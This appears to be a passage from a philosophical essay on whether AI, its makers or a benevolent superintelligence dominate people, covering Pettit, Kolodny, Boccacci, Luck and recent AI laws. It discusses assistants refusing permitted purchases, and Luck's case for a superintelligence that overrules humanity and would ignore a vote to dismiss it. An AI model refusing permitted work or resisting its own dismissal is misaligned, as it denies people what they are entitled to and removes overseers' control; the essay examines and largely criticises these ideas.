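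This also makes sense on the republican view. An assistant that declines a task leaves you where you were before you had the assistant, so at first its makers have not interfered with you. They gain power over you as other ways of doing the task disappear, even if they mean well. The makers of the meat-free assistant may be sincerely trying to help animals and improve their customers' health, but a customer who wants sausages still depends on their permission.

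Steingrüber and Baum want to know whether the risk of coercion is a good reason to let the affected public, rather than experts, decide what an AI's values should be. They think that four claims would all have to be true:

1. Companies can coerce users through an AI's values.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic decision about the values would justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify the coercion themselves.

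Each of these claims is hard to establish. The second is supported by reasonable disagreement about ethics, since a company can't simply say that its values are correct. But if we are that uncertain about ethics, it is hard to insist that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that we may be surer about some moral claims than others. The third claim raises the problem of who chooses the voting rules, and people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide an AI. The fourth is doubtful because experts could prevent the coercion without a vote by keeping a range of AIs available. They might also use a method designed for moral uncertainty, such as giving each ethical theory a weight and choosing the option that scores best overall.

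An AI model's refusal to help make a bomb is easier to defend than its refusal to buy meat. Most countries already have laws against making bombs, so a company that builds this refusal into its model is enforcing a rule that citizens share in controlling. No such law forbids buying meat. This suggests that a company's power over its users is most objectionable where it restricts them more than the law does and leaves them no alternative.

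### An AI that never refuses its owners

A model that always obeyed the people in charge of it would create the opposite danger. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop an argument by the philosopher Simon Friederich. They call the group whose goals a superintelligence pursues its "alignment target". If this group is a company's board, the AI gives weight to what other people want only as far as the board cares about them. The directors could use the AI to take control of everyone else. Anyone who believes that a misaligned superintelligence could overpower humanity should therefore believe that the people directing an aligned one could too.

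The argument does not apply if the alignment target includes everyone whose interests matter morally, because then there are no outsiders for the AI to ignore. But people's wishes conflict, so somebody would have to decide how the AI should weigh them, and could later retrain it to weigh them differently.

They also distinguish an AI whose goals match its target's current goals from one that keeps following the target's goals as they change. Only the second would be a reliable tool for a ruler whose plans took years and had to adapt along the way. An AI with fixed goals would be harder to misuse in this way, but also harder for anyone to correct.

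Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are mainly worried about misuse. Republican philosophers would object even without misuse, because whoever directed a sufficiently capable and obedient AI would dominate other people. Human rulers have usually needed soldiers, clerks and engineers who could refuse to cooperate. Such an AI could replace all of them, and then even a kind director would answer to nobody. Political control of whoever directs an AI therefore becomes more important as alignment improves.

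### Who gains power from the current checks

Several American states now regulate the companies that develop the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits in Illinois, the first state to require them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

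| Measure | What it requires | What regulators or evaluators gain | What the people affected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistle-blowers | Information about incidents | Information, and safer ways for employees to speak up |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Information, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Information |
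| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 | An outside check on the companies | Little directly |
| Amodei's proposals | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Power to block risky training | Little directly |

The state laws mainly require companies to disclose information. Disclosure helps with oversight, since the Dutch parliament could not supervise a model it knew nothing about, but it does not by itself give people control over a system. The penalties are also modest. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

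Amodei's plan would go further, because a government could stop a company from training a dangerous model. Citizens would share in this control to the extent that they controlled their government. People in other countries would have no vote, although many would use the same models, so Hamilton calls for supranational institutions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Whatever Amodei's motives, this objection matters for freedom because if strict rules kept new companies out, people would have fewer AIs to choose from, and the remaining developers could more easily coerce users through their models' values.

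These measures are mostly about safety, so they would do little for someone whose assistant refuses to buy meat. The refusal is not a safety incident, and an auditor might find that the assistant follows its published framework exactly. The measures also would not give users a way to contest the values a company had chosen. An executive who used an obedient AI to gain political influence legally might have nothing to report.

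Democratic participation in alignment could give users some of the control they lack, but it would need legal force, as would consulting the housing trust's tenants. Maas notes that under the European Union's AI Act, operators of high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders" when assessing a system's effects. A company can comply with that wording without involving anyone. She also objects that much of the detail will come from technical standards, which private bodies write with the help of industry employees who may have no training in human rights. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

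Maas proposes that the law put an independent person or panel on each design team to decide which groups the developers should consult and to check that they take the answers seriously. Developers would have to publish what people told them and what they did about it, and participants could contest the result. This would give some of the people affected real influence before a system was in use, when it is easiest to change. The proposal would have helped Dutch parents only if the panel had included people like them and could have stopped the tax authorities from using citizenship as a risk factor.

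Citizens could also help set the values of an AI system that millions of people share. A country might choose 200 people by lot to decide which legal purchases a shopping assistant may refuse to make, and require every company to follow their decision for two years. Companies could then no longer make this choice alone. But the panel might still let assistants refuse to buy meat, so people who eat it would also need access to a different assistant or a butcher who takes orders in person.

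## Whether the wrong is lost freedom or lower standing

Lazar objects to unaccountable platforms largely because they leave people unequal, and someone could object to the kindly master on the same ground. On this view, an enslaved person who does as they please all day has lost little freedom but is wronged by being made unequal. Pettit holds that the person is less free. Boccacci (2023) argues in *Domination and Freedom* that they may have plenty of freedom but that it is worth less to them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who published a book on social hierarchy in 2023, thinks the wrong is that the master stands above them. All three condemn an ordinary slave owner but disagree about AI.

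### Freedom that is worth less

Boccacci accepts Berlin's idea of freedom as non-interference, and Carter and Kramer's way of measuring it by the combinations of options people have. But he doubts that this measure is enough. Suppose a slave's master rarely asks her to work and lets her use his wealth, and that without him she would be destitute. If we only count options, she is freer as his slave than she would be if he freed her. Boccacci finds this hard to believe, and suggests that her freedom has lost quality rather than quantity.

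Basic liberties such as speech and religion normally help make someone a free citizen, but a slave whose master allows her all of them is still not a free citizen. She may also adopt her master's religion out of deference and admiration, even though he would have let her keep her own, so her religious freedom does little for her autonomy. She may lose self-respect, too, because she knows she acts only with his permission. Boccacci thinks this loss of self-respect is what Pettit's eyeball test really detects.

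Freedom is also less useful if you can't rely on it. Boccacci imagines a slave who can have lunch now and coffee later, or the reverse. Lunch is worth 5 to her now or 10 later, and coffee is worth 7 now or 15 later. If she were sure of both, she would eat first, for a total of 20 instead of 17. But her master may call her away before the second. If *p* is the chance that he doesn't, eating first is better only when

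5 + 15*p* > 7 + 10*p*, or *p* > 0.4.

If she can't estimate *p*, she may plan badly even on a day when he leaves her alone.

A reliably benevolent AI would spare people most of this last loss, since they could count on it to leave them alone. Their self-respect would depend on how they saw their position, and people who rarely thought about the AI might lose none. Admiration is a more serious danger, because people would find much to admire in a superintelligence. They might adopt its opinions unasked, as the slave adopts her master's religion. On Boccacci's view, people would lose civic status however they felt, because nobody can be a free citizen while subject to arbitrary power.

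Boccacci makes an exception for Kramer's gentle giant, who he thinks has none of these effects on his neighbours. This is hard to reconcile with another of his arguments, in which a slave who usually chooses between apples and pears is one day offered oranges and strawberries as well. We normally value a wider choice for its own sake, even if we still take the apple, but Boccacci doubts that the slave's wider choice has this value, because it is the master's concession. The giant's neighbours also have their options only because he lets them, and it is unclear why this should make the slave's options less valuable but not theirs. Perhaps the difference is that the giant lives in the hills and hands nothing out. A superintelligence that supplied people's food and homes would be much more like the master.

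### Being beneath another person

Political philosophers usually appeal to two kinds of claim that people have on one another. We can ask others to make our lives better when this doesn't burden them too much, and to respect the boundaries of our persons. According to *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp 2023), Kolodny adds a third claim, not to be set beneath another natural person.

In Kolodny's theory, a hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard. In a review of the book, *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) explains that "regard" means favourable treatment such as courtesy and respect. Such inequalities are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if something tempers them, for example if they are brief or easy to escape. A flight attendant can order passengers about, but only on the plane.

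Kolodny argues for the third claim indirectly. He thinks that without it we cannot fully explain why discrimination and corruption are wrong, or why even a just state has to justify its power over people. Kolodny (2024) calls this case "ultimately cumulative". Sharp finds the case powerful but objects that Kolodny never says what interest the third claim protects, whereas a claim to a better life rests on an obvious interest.

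As Pettit reads the theory, greater power puts one person above another only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it, for instance by feeling grateful that it goes unused. Pettit objects that this makes goodwill too effective a remedy. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife, Nora. Pettit thinks the theory implies that her subordination would end if Torvald wished her only good and regretted having the power, even though the law that gave it to him would still be in force. The theory also seems to make Nora partly to blame if she is not defiant.

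The kindly slave owner would be judged more harshly than Torvald, who can't repeal the marriage laws. The owner could free his slave at any time, and by keeping her he presumably shows that he welcomes his power.

### Kolodny's argument against non-domination

Kolodny thinks that republicans have misunderstood their own examples, and that words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer to being beneath someone. Pettit answers that they refer to being at someone's mercy. The examples can't settle this, because a slave is both. Kolodny also has an argument that the republican ideal is impossible to achieve:

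1. A will dominates you if it can encroach on your choices, however firmly it is disposed not to.
2. Any kind of will can do this, including a group's.
3. If everyone else willed to encroach on you, they would succeed.
4. So there is always some will that can encroach on you.
5. So you are never free from domination, whatever the law says.

If he is right, no institution could satisfy a complaint against domination. A complaint against inferiority is easier to satisfy because it concerns only how actual people stand in relation to one another.

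Pettit accepts the second premise, and he accepts the first as long as the will belongs to an agent that already exists and knows what it can do. He rejects the third because, as he and Lovett argued in the jogger's case, people who wish you harm can't act together until they know of one another's wishes. They might find out and organise, so it is possible *that* some agent will come to have power over you, but it is not yet possible *for* any agent to interfere. The first kind of possibility warrants worry in proportion to how likely it is, while the second gives you a complaint even if the agent will almost certainly leave you alone.

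Kolodny had already considered this answer. He replies that ignorance of one's potential allies is hardly an external constraint, and that the truth would probably come out. Pettit dismisses the first point as irrelevant. He grants the second, but says it shows only that domination is likely to come. His position is at least consistent, since he says the same of the bank clerk who doesn't know that a password would open your account.

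Kolodny also takes up Simpson's objection that citizens who can restrain their government could persecute anyone they liked. He adds that they would only have to stop restraining it. Pettit replies that citizens have shared plans for restraining a government, such as voting and going to court, but no shared plan for ceasing to restrain it. Similarly, drivers cooperate in following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a plan for attacking cyclists. Citizens could let a check lapse without a plan, for example if nobody bothered to vote. That would be dangerous, but nobody would be exercising a power.

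This reply would not help a company that restrains a powerful AI. Its managers can tell the engineers to remove a restriction tomorrow, and the engineers will know what to do. Kolodny's argument therefore seems to work against the company even if it fails against the citizens of a republic. When the controller is a superintelligence, Pettit doesn't need the reply, because he can call one existing agent a master without saying the same of everybody's neighbours.

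### Whether a person can be beneath an AI

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, writes that "only natural individuals" can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other. In his book he calls it "a kind of category mistake" to think that a person could rank below a collective body. He had states and companies in mind, but an AI is not a natural individual either, so on his account nobody can be subordinate to a superintelligence, however powerful. Kolodny also remarks that a solitary hermit has no master. Taken literally, this would be true even if an AI controlled the hermit's food, boat and door locks.

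The restriction is easier to defend for states than for AI, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a woman to rank above or below France. An AI can hold a conversation, give orders and receive deference, so it at least makes sense to ask whether a person ranks above or below it. Kolodny says only that the restriction "seems plausible in itself". He offers no deeper ground for claims against inferiority that could help settle whether they apply to machines. If people have these claims because inferiority damages their self-respect, an AI could presumably do that damage too.

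His theory applies much more clearly to the people behind an AI. He observes that "when the robes and badges are stripped away", the state is other people, and the same is true of a company. He also holds that you are subordinate to any party that controls how another uses its power over you. The housing office's tenants are therefore subordinate to whoever directs the agent that freezes payments. Ten years later, when the office has lost control of the agent, they are subordinate to nobody, although the agent can do everything to them that it could before. Pettit would say that the agent has replaced whoever directed it as their master.

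A benevolent superintelligence that replaced every boss, landlord and minister, and treated everyone alike, might end social hierarchy as Kolodny understands it. People who dislike the idea of being an AI's pets will feel that his account misses what bothers them. Kolodny could partly agree, since he allows that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable even when nobody is superior. But this objection is close to Pettit's, and Kolodny finds it less compelling than his own.

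The two theories also disagree about Rosa's housing trust. Its directors are natural persons, but there are two tempering factors. Their power covers only housing, and judges hold them to rules based on need. Tenants have no vote, but Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is always necessary, so Rosa may not be beneath the directors, even though she is unfree on Pettit's later account. If the directors began to accept gifts from tenants grateful for another year without a rule change, the complaint on Kolodny's theory would be stronger, although the directors' legal powers would be the same.

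An AI that is only a tool can still put some people below others. Kolodny imagines a society in which drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never to Black ones. Refusing someone a lift doesn't seem to interfere with their choices, yet the pattern puts Black hitchhikers below white ones. Software that matched drivers with hitchhikers and had learned the same pattern would have the same effect, even without a will of its own.

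### Status that society confers

Gädeke would call the hitchhikers' situation domination. As Icardi (2025) explains in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Gädeke distinguishes opportunistic power from robust power, and only robust power counts as domination. A mugger whom any passer-by would stop has only opportunistic power, while a man who attacks a woman in a society whose norms favour men has robust power. This distinction avoids Kolodny's conclusion that domination is everywhere, because the mere possibility of interference is no longer enough for domination.

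Kolodny replies that Gädeke has given up on domination and is describing hierarchy, which supports his view that non-domination is "an unstable amalgam" of two concerns, invasion and rank. Icardi thinks her version still has an advantage, because it can explain the complaint of an unemployed woman who is low in the hierarchy but has no boss. Kolodny says he can explain such cases too, as cases of having less power *in comparison with* others. Their remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "domination".

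A superintelligence's power would last, unlike the mugger's, but at first it might come entirely from the machine's own abilities, with no law or custom behind it. Read strictly, Gädeke's theory would not count this as domination until courts took the machine's word over a resident's and schools taught children not to question it.

### The eyeball test without eyeballs

Sparrow applies Pettit's eyeball test to superintelligence. He notes that an AI probably won't have eyes, and that looking into its security cameras is unlikely to reassure us that it thinks of us as equals. He predicts that people would pander to it. They would also find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. Even people who felt no fear would know that they survived only because it let them.

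Sparrow uses the test to find out whether people feel dominated, and he treats their feelings as evidence of whether they are. Pettit uses it to judge whether they have good reason for fear or deference. People who trusted a friendly superintelligence completely might pass Sparrow's version. They might also pass Pettit's, because a slave's reason to avoid displeasing a kindly master would not apply to an AI that flattery didn't sway. To fail them, Pettit would have to say that the AI's power was a good reason for fear however unlikely the AI was to use it, and his critics dispute that. The test therefore supports his verdict on human masters better than his verdict on a superintelligence.

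If people did try to please the AI, we would also need to know why. Pettit excludes deference that comes from wanting someone's affection or patronage. A man who flatters a superintelligence because he hopes it will cure his mother first behaves like a courtier, but his flattery alone doesn't show that he fears interference.

### Whether greater ability means higher standing

Sparrow thinks that people could never relate to a superintelligence as equals, because they would not be equal to it. This is plainly true of ability but less clearly true of standing, since a citizen with a learning disability and a brilliant physicist can have the same rights and the same claim to respect.

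According to *Constructing Moral Equality*, defenders of moral equality usually believe in a threshold, beyond which everyone belongs to a community of equals and differences no longer affect their moral status. If they are right, the arrival of a mind far above the threshold would not lower our moral status. On the rival view, the concern a creature deserves depends on where it sits along a spectrum, so a superintelligence might deserve more than we do. One difficulty with the threshold view is that it seems to set human beings apart from the rest of nature. People who rank animals below themselves for being less intelligent can't easily object if something more intelligent ranks them lower, unless they can explain why the threshold falls just below humans.

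Jake Zuehl takes a narrower view of hierarchy than Kolodny does. According to a summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he argues that all hierarchy consists in unequal respect, and that only inequality in one kind, which he calls consideration, is objectionable. If he is right, having less ability or power is not enough to lower anyone's standing.

Suppose an AI in a sealed laboratory answers mathematicians' questions and is far better at mathematics than any of them. It may hurt their pride, but it can't stop them from doing anything, and they are still one another's equals. Now suppose a city connects the AI to its courts, and judges start to believe it whenever it contradicts a witness. The witnesses now have lower standing, although the AI is no cleverer than before. Judges could restore their standing by listening to them again. Ability alone therefore doesn't seem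 to change anyone's standing. The distinction between ability and standing may be hard to maintain with a superintelligence, because it could use its ability to gain power whether or not anyone chose to defer to it.

The table assumes that the people affected have no effective control over the superintelligence or the operator.

| What is wrong | Benevolent superintelligence | Benevolent operator | AI that is only a tool |
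|---|---|---|---|
| People are less free (Pettit) | Yes | Yes | Not because of the tool, though whoever controls it may dominate them |
| Their freedom is worth less (Boccacci) | Probably, unless it keeps its distance as the giant does | Yes, especially if they defer to the operator or can't plan | Not because of the tool |
| They are beneath another person (Kolodny) | No, because it is not a natural person | Yes, beneath the people who run it, unless something tempers their power | Not beneath the tool, though it may put some people below others |
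| Society gives them lower status (Gädeke) | Only once laws and customs support its authority | Yes, if laws and customs support its power | Not beneath the tool, though it may reinforce existing inequalities |

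## Whether a good master could be worth accepting

Even if the republicans are right that a superintelligence nobody could stop would dominate people however kind it was, people might still be better off with it. Luck goes further and argues that if a friendly superintelligence turned out to be bad for us, our loss of freedom would not be the reason, as long as the superintelligence was the right kind of agent to dominate us. He is not confident that it would be, and he says that developing one may well be very bad.

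### The comparison with God

Luck replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God" in Sparrow's argument. The resulting argument is that people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. Since God could interfere in their choices at will, they should not want God to exist. Luck needs only the idea of a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the superintelligence, so it makes no difference whether God exists or has ever intervened in the world.

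Sparrow's reasons apply to God with little change. God's goodness would not give people any control, they could not overthrow God, and they could not look God in the eye as an equal. Luck concludes that anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe in God, must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Some people will accept the conclusion instead. In the Bible, Job loses his children, property and health after God allows Satan to test him. He complains that his accuser is also his judge, and that no higher authority can hear his case. This is very close to a republican complaint, and telling Job that God is good would not answer it. Many believers would agree that God has this power over them but see nothing wrong with it. Parents name their sons Abdullah, which means servant or slave of God, as an honour. Other believers would rather change the theology. *Reformed Theology and the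 Politics of Divine Authority* (2025) describes a strand of Reformed Protestant thought whose proponents are eager to remove domination from their account of God.

Believers can also reply, more simply, that God's power over people is bad in one respect but that it is still better overall if God exists. This resolves the believer's difficulty, but it does not show that domination by a good being is harmless, a claim closer to what Luck wants to say.

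Wanting God to exist also differs from building a superintelligence, because hoping for God puts nobody under God's power. A company that builds a superintelligence puts billions of people under a master, including those who would rather not have one. Luck thinks it would be suspect to wish that no benevolent, vastly superior alien civilisation existed. That may be right, but you could be glad that the aliens exist and still object to your neighbour inviting them to take charge.

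God is also good by definition on the account Luck uses, whereas a superintelligence would be only as good as its makers managed to make it. Luck cites research by Karataş and Cutright in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept decisions by AI, and he hopes to use this finding against Sparrow. The finding seems at least as good a reason to be wary of comparing AI to God, because people may come to trust a product as they would a perfect being.

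### Two futures and "optimal" freedom

Luck argues for accepting some domination mainly by comparing two imagined futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to develop technologies that transform human life. People become decadent despite the AI's efforts, and to protect their luxuries they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack before it begins.

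Most people will prefer the future in which the AI stops the attack. Sparrow said that people could stay free only if the AI was unable to act against their interests. Luck replies that we should instead want an AI that never acts against our interests *for the wrong reasons*. It would give us what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while the AI can still interfere when that is right. It would not step in every time somebody did wrong. Luck thinks it would be wrong for the AI to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because the parent's freedom matters more, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

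In both cases, as in the attack on the aliens, the AI protects someone else. Nearly every theory of freedom allows this, and republicans have a particular reason to allow it when humanity is about to dominate the rest of the galaxy. The examples don't support letting an AI overrule people for their own good. The resident who climbs without a rope threatens nobody, so someone could agree with Luck about the aliens and still want the AI to leave her alone.

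Optimal freedom is also not quite the freedom Pettit has in mind. An AI that holds back interferes with people less, but it doesn't give them more republican freedom. To do that, it would have to give up some of its power. This is possible because, as Luck points out, non-domination comes in degrees for Pettit. An AI that could disable a war fleet but couldn't lock anyone's front door would dominate people less than an AI that could do both.

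### Whether adults are like children

Luck's everyday example of acceptable domination is parenting. Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that nobody could raise children well without some power to act against the children's interests with impunity. Parents make many small decisions every day, and the state could prevent every selfish one only by watching them constantly, which would destroy the intimacy that children need. She concludes that some domination of children is justified but regrettable, and should be kept to the minimum that adequate care requires.

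The minimum power she would leave parents is well below what most have now. She would not let them refuse a vaccination that would benefit the child. Above all, she would not let them shut other caring adults out of the child's life. Every child would go to day care from an early age and have something like a secular godparent, so that if care at home failed, the child could turn to another adult.

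Luck says he is not claiming that adults are too immature to govern themselves. He uses parents only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The example does show this, but most of Gheaus's reasons don't apply to adults living under an AI. Children cannot yet run their own lives, and raising them is partly meant to make them able to. She thinks they need affectionate human beings "rather than robots" to look after them. She does allow that adults make themselves vulnerable to the people they love, and that accepting some domination for the sake of love may be permissible. But nobody could leave a superintelligence that ran the world the way an adult can leave a lover.

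If we nevertheless held an AI to the standards that Gheaus sets for parents, it could have no more power than people's welfare required. It would have to share that power with others who could step in if it failed, and help people become able to manage without it. An AI that kept people comfortable but dependent on it forever would not meet the last of these conditions.

Gheaus contrasts parents with kindly slave owners in *Having slaves and raising children*. A slave owner can free his slaves, but a parent who gave up custody to the state would hardly help the child. A benevolent superintelligence could be in either position. If it could hand back its power without harming anyone, it would have no better excuse for keeping it than the slave owner has. If people depended on it so heavily that millions would die when it stepped down, it would be more like a parent, though people could still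 blame whoever let them become so dependent.

Philosophers of religion have a similar disagreement about God. Nicholas Hadsell argues that God has authority over us because he is our parent, and parents need authority to carry out their duties to their children. Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, replies that this is the wrong model for adults, and that God deals with them mainly through a covenant, or solemn agreement. A covenant with a superintelligence would treat people more like adults than parental care would. But no court could make the superintelligence keep the agreement, so on Pettit's account people would still be at its mercy.

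### Who judges when to overrule people

Luck tells us that humanity has been corrupted in the future where the AI steps in, and that the AI is right, but the people living then might know neither of these things. Suppose an AI closes the world's largest observatories because it predicts that a discovery made there would lead to a war of conquest in two hundred years. People will see the observatories close and no war follow, whether the prediction was correct or the AI was mistaken and there was never going to be a war.

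*There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki 2024), a published reply to Luck, calls the idea of being "rightly dominated" highly problematic if we grasp how the superintelligence works, and even more problematic if we don't. The observatories suggest that ignorance makes things worse because people could not tell right domination from wrong. If they understood the AI and saw that it had good reasons, they could often act on those reasons themselves and would need only its advice. Luck could answer that his decadent humans might understand the reasons but not care about them.

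The dispute resembles an older one about whether the wisest people should rule. As Rost explains, the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that rule by "guardians" demands more knowledge and virtue than any group of people has ever shown. A benevolent superintelligence might be the first candidate to have enough of both. But the philosopher David Estlund thinks that knowing more does not by itself give someone the right to be in charge. Your doctor may know better than you whether you should have an operation, but the decision is yours. This objection is strong against an AI that manages people's own lives, but much weaker against one that stops them from killing somebody else, since they had no right to decide that.

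### A check that people control

Something has to stop the attack on the aliens, but it need not be an AI that rules over people. While people are still decent, they could instruct the AI never to help anyone attack another civilisation, much as Andrea instructed Bob to keep her keys. An AI that only refused to help would not need the power to stop anyone. In Luck's story the AI helped humanity develop its technology, so a refusal might slow the attackers a great deal, even if they could eventually build a fleet without the AI's help.

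No arrangement can both leave people in final control and guarantee that they will never do anything terrible. If people can cancel the instruction at ten years' notice, a corrupted humanity can wait ten years and then attack. If they can never cancel it, their descendants will live under a rule they had no part in making and cannot change.

Human constitutions have the same limitation, and people usually respond to it by making terrible decisions slow and difficult. Ten years' notice would give opponents of the war time to organise and require its supporters to win several elections in a row. Such delays are less reliable than a perfectly good superintelligence with the power to step in. But Luck's comparison leaves out the possibility that the superintelligence itself goes wrong. Nobody can say at present whether people under slow and divided institutions are more likely to do something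 terrible than an AI with nothing to stop it.

A narrow, permanent safeguard might be a reasonable compromise. A machine that could disable interstellar weapons and do nothing else would dominate people only in the choice to use those weapons, which hardly anyone thinks people are entitled to make. But its designers would have to confine a superintelligence to that one task, or find a way to do it with a much less capable system.

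### Whether people could vote for AI rule

Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether a benevolent superintelligence should govern it, and 60 per cent vote yes. The other 40 per cent get a master they voted against. If the AI's power crosses the border, people in other countries get a master they had no vote on. Rost mentions researchers who argue that developing superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity would be an impermissible imposition. Taken literally, this requirement amounts to a ban, because somebody will always refuse.

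On Pettit's account, even a unanimous vote would not make people free. Someone who willingly sells herself into slavery is still a slave. If she knew what she was agreeing to, she can hardly complain that the buyer tricked her, but she can still complain that she now has no way out.

So the vote would have to stay revocable. Rost discusses a theory on which a government is like a trustee. People need not have chosen their trustee, but it must act in their interest and they must be able to dismiss it. He finds this the most promising theory for justifying a limited role for AI in government, but warns that the gap in ability between people and the AI threatens their power to dismiss it. If the AI only promises to leave when voted out, people can dismiss it only if it keeps that promise.

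The AI in Luck's better future could not even make this promise sincerely. People planning to attack the aliens would vote it out first, so to prevent the attack it would have to be willing to ignore the vote. A country therefore cannot have both an AI ruler that it can always dismiss and the protection that makes Luck's example attractive.

Nobody born after the referendum would have voted in it, and eighty years later almost none of the voters would be alive, unless the AI had made people live much longer. People don't choose the state they are born into, but republicans don't think this makes them unfree, provided they have an equal share in controlling it as adults. Later generations under an AI would likewise need an equal share in controlling the AI. A vote every ten years on whether to keep it might provide this, if people could enforce the result and knew enough about life without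 the AI to compare the two.

### Weighing lives against freedom

Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's health service and prevents 10,000 deaths a year. A version that needs accountable human officials to approve its plans prevents only 9,000, because approval takes time. Giving up control would then save 1,000 more lives a year, since people could save the other 9,000 anyway. A list of the things a friendly superintelligence could do is therefore a poor guide to what people would lose by keeping control. We also need to know how many of those things a controlled AI could do. If nobody can control a superintelligence, we have to compare it with the best AI that people can control, and the difference might be much larger.

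A thousand deaths a year is a high price for human approval, and a republican who would pay it owes the families an explanation. But an AI outside human control might also turn out not to be benevolent. If the danger is that it kills everyone, and the controlled version carries no such danger, the expected losses equal the gain when the yearly risk is

1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent.

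If the risk is higher than this, the controlled version saves more lives on average, so people can choose it without considering freedom. They have to choose between lives and freedom only if the risk is lower, as it would be if the AI were as reliably friendly as Sparrow assumes.

Republican theory does not specify how many lives freedom is worth. Gheaus follows Lovett in treating non-domination as one good among others, which allows people to give up some of it for something better. Luck notes that for Pettit freedom is also necessary for other goods, including justice and democracy, so people who gave up their freedom would lose those too. It might be reasonable for a parent whose child is dying to choose the uncontrolled AI and for someone who grew up under a dictatorship to refuse it.

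There is some reason to start with AI that people control, because they can hand over control later but may never get it back once they do. However, some people would die in the meantime who might otherwise have lived, so the argument is weaker the more lives are at stake.

If an unfriendly superintelligence is certain to arrive unless a friendly one prevents it, people would have a master either way, and concern for freedom would give them no reason to refuse the friendly one. That certainty deserves close scrutiny, though, because claiming it helps anyone who wants to build the friendly one justify doing so. People would be freer under an enforceable agreement to build neither.

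### Proposals to halt or ban superintelligence

To protect freedom, Sparrow would halt any research that might lead to superintelligence. A legal ban could also protect freedom, even if its supporters wanted it for other reasons.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

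Supporters of the bill mostly talk about danger. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti 2026) quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the current path will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Sanders asks whether we want a superintelligence that could act independently of human control. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office, the bill is meant to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. This argument is closer to a republican one because it objects to the power of the machines and of the people who build them.

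The bill's definition of superintelligence is nearer still. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Both parts concern what a system can do, so a friendly superintelligence would be as illegal as a hostile one. The ban would also be permanent, but if safety were the only concern, it would make more sense to lift it once researchers knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

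| Proposal | Main reason | Would it rule out a superintelligence known to be friendly? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's halt to research | Freedom | Yes |
| The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill | Safety and human control | Yes |
| The pause in the same bill | Safety | Only until the new agency had set its rules |

"Human control" can mean control by very few people. If a company firmly controlled its superintelligence, the machine would be under human control, but everyone outside the company would be under the company's power.

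A ban would avoid that problem if it worked everywhere. If it worked only in the United States, Americans could end up under a superintelligence built abroad, over which they would have no vote or legal claim. The new agency would need wide powers to monitor AI systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Republicans would want courts and Congress to be able to check how it used those powers. People have much more experience of controlling a government department than of controlling a superintelligence.
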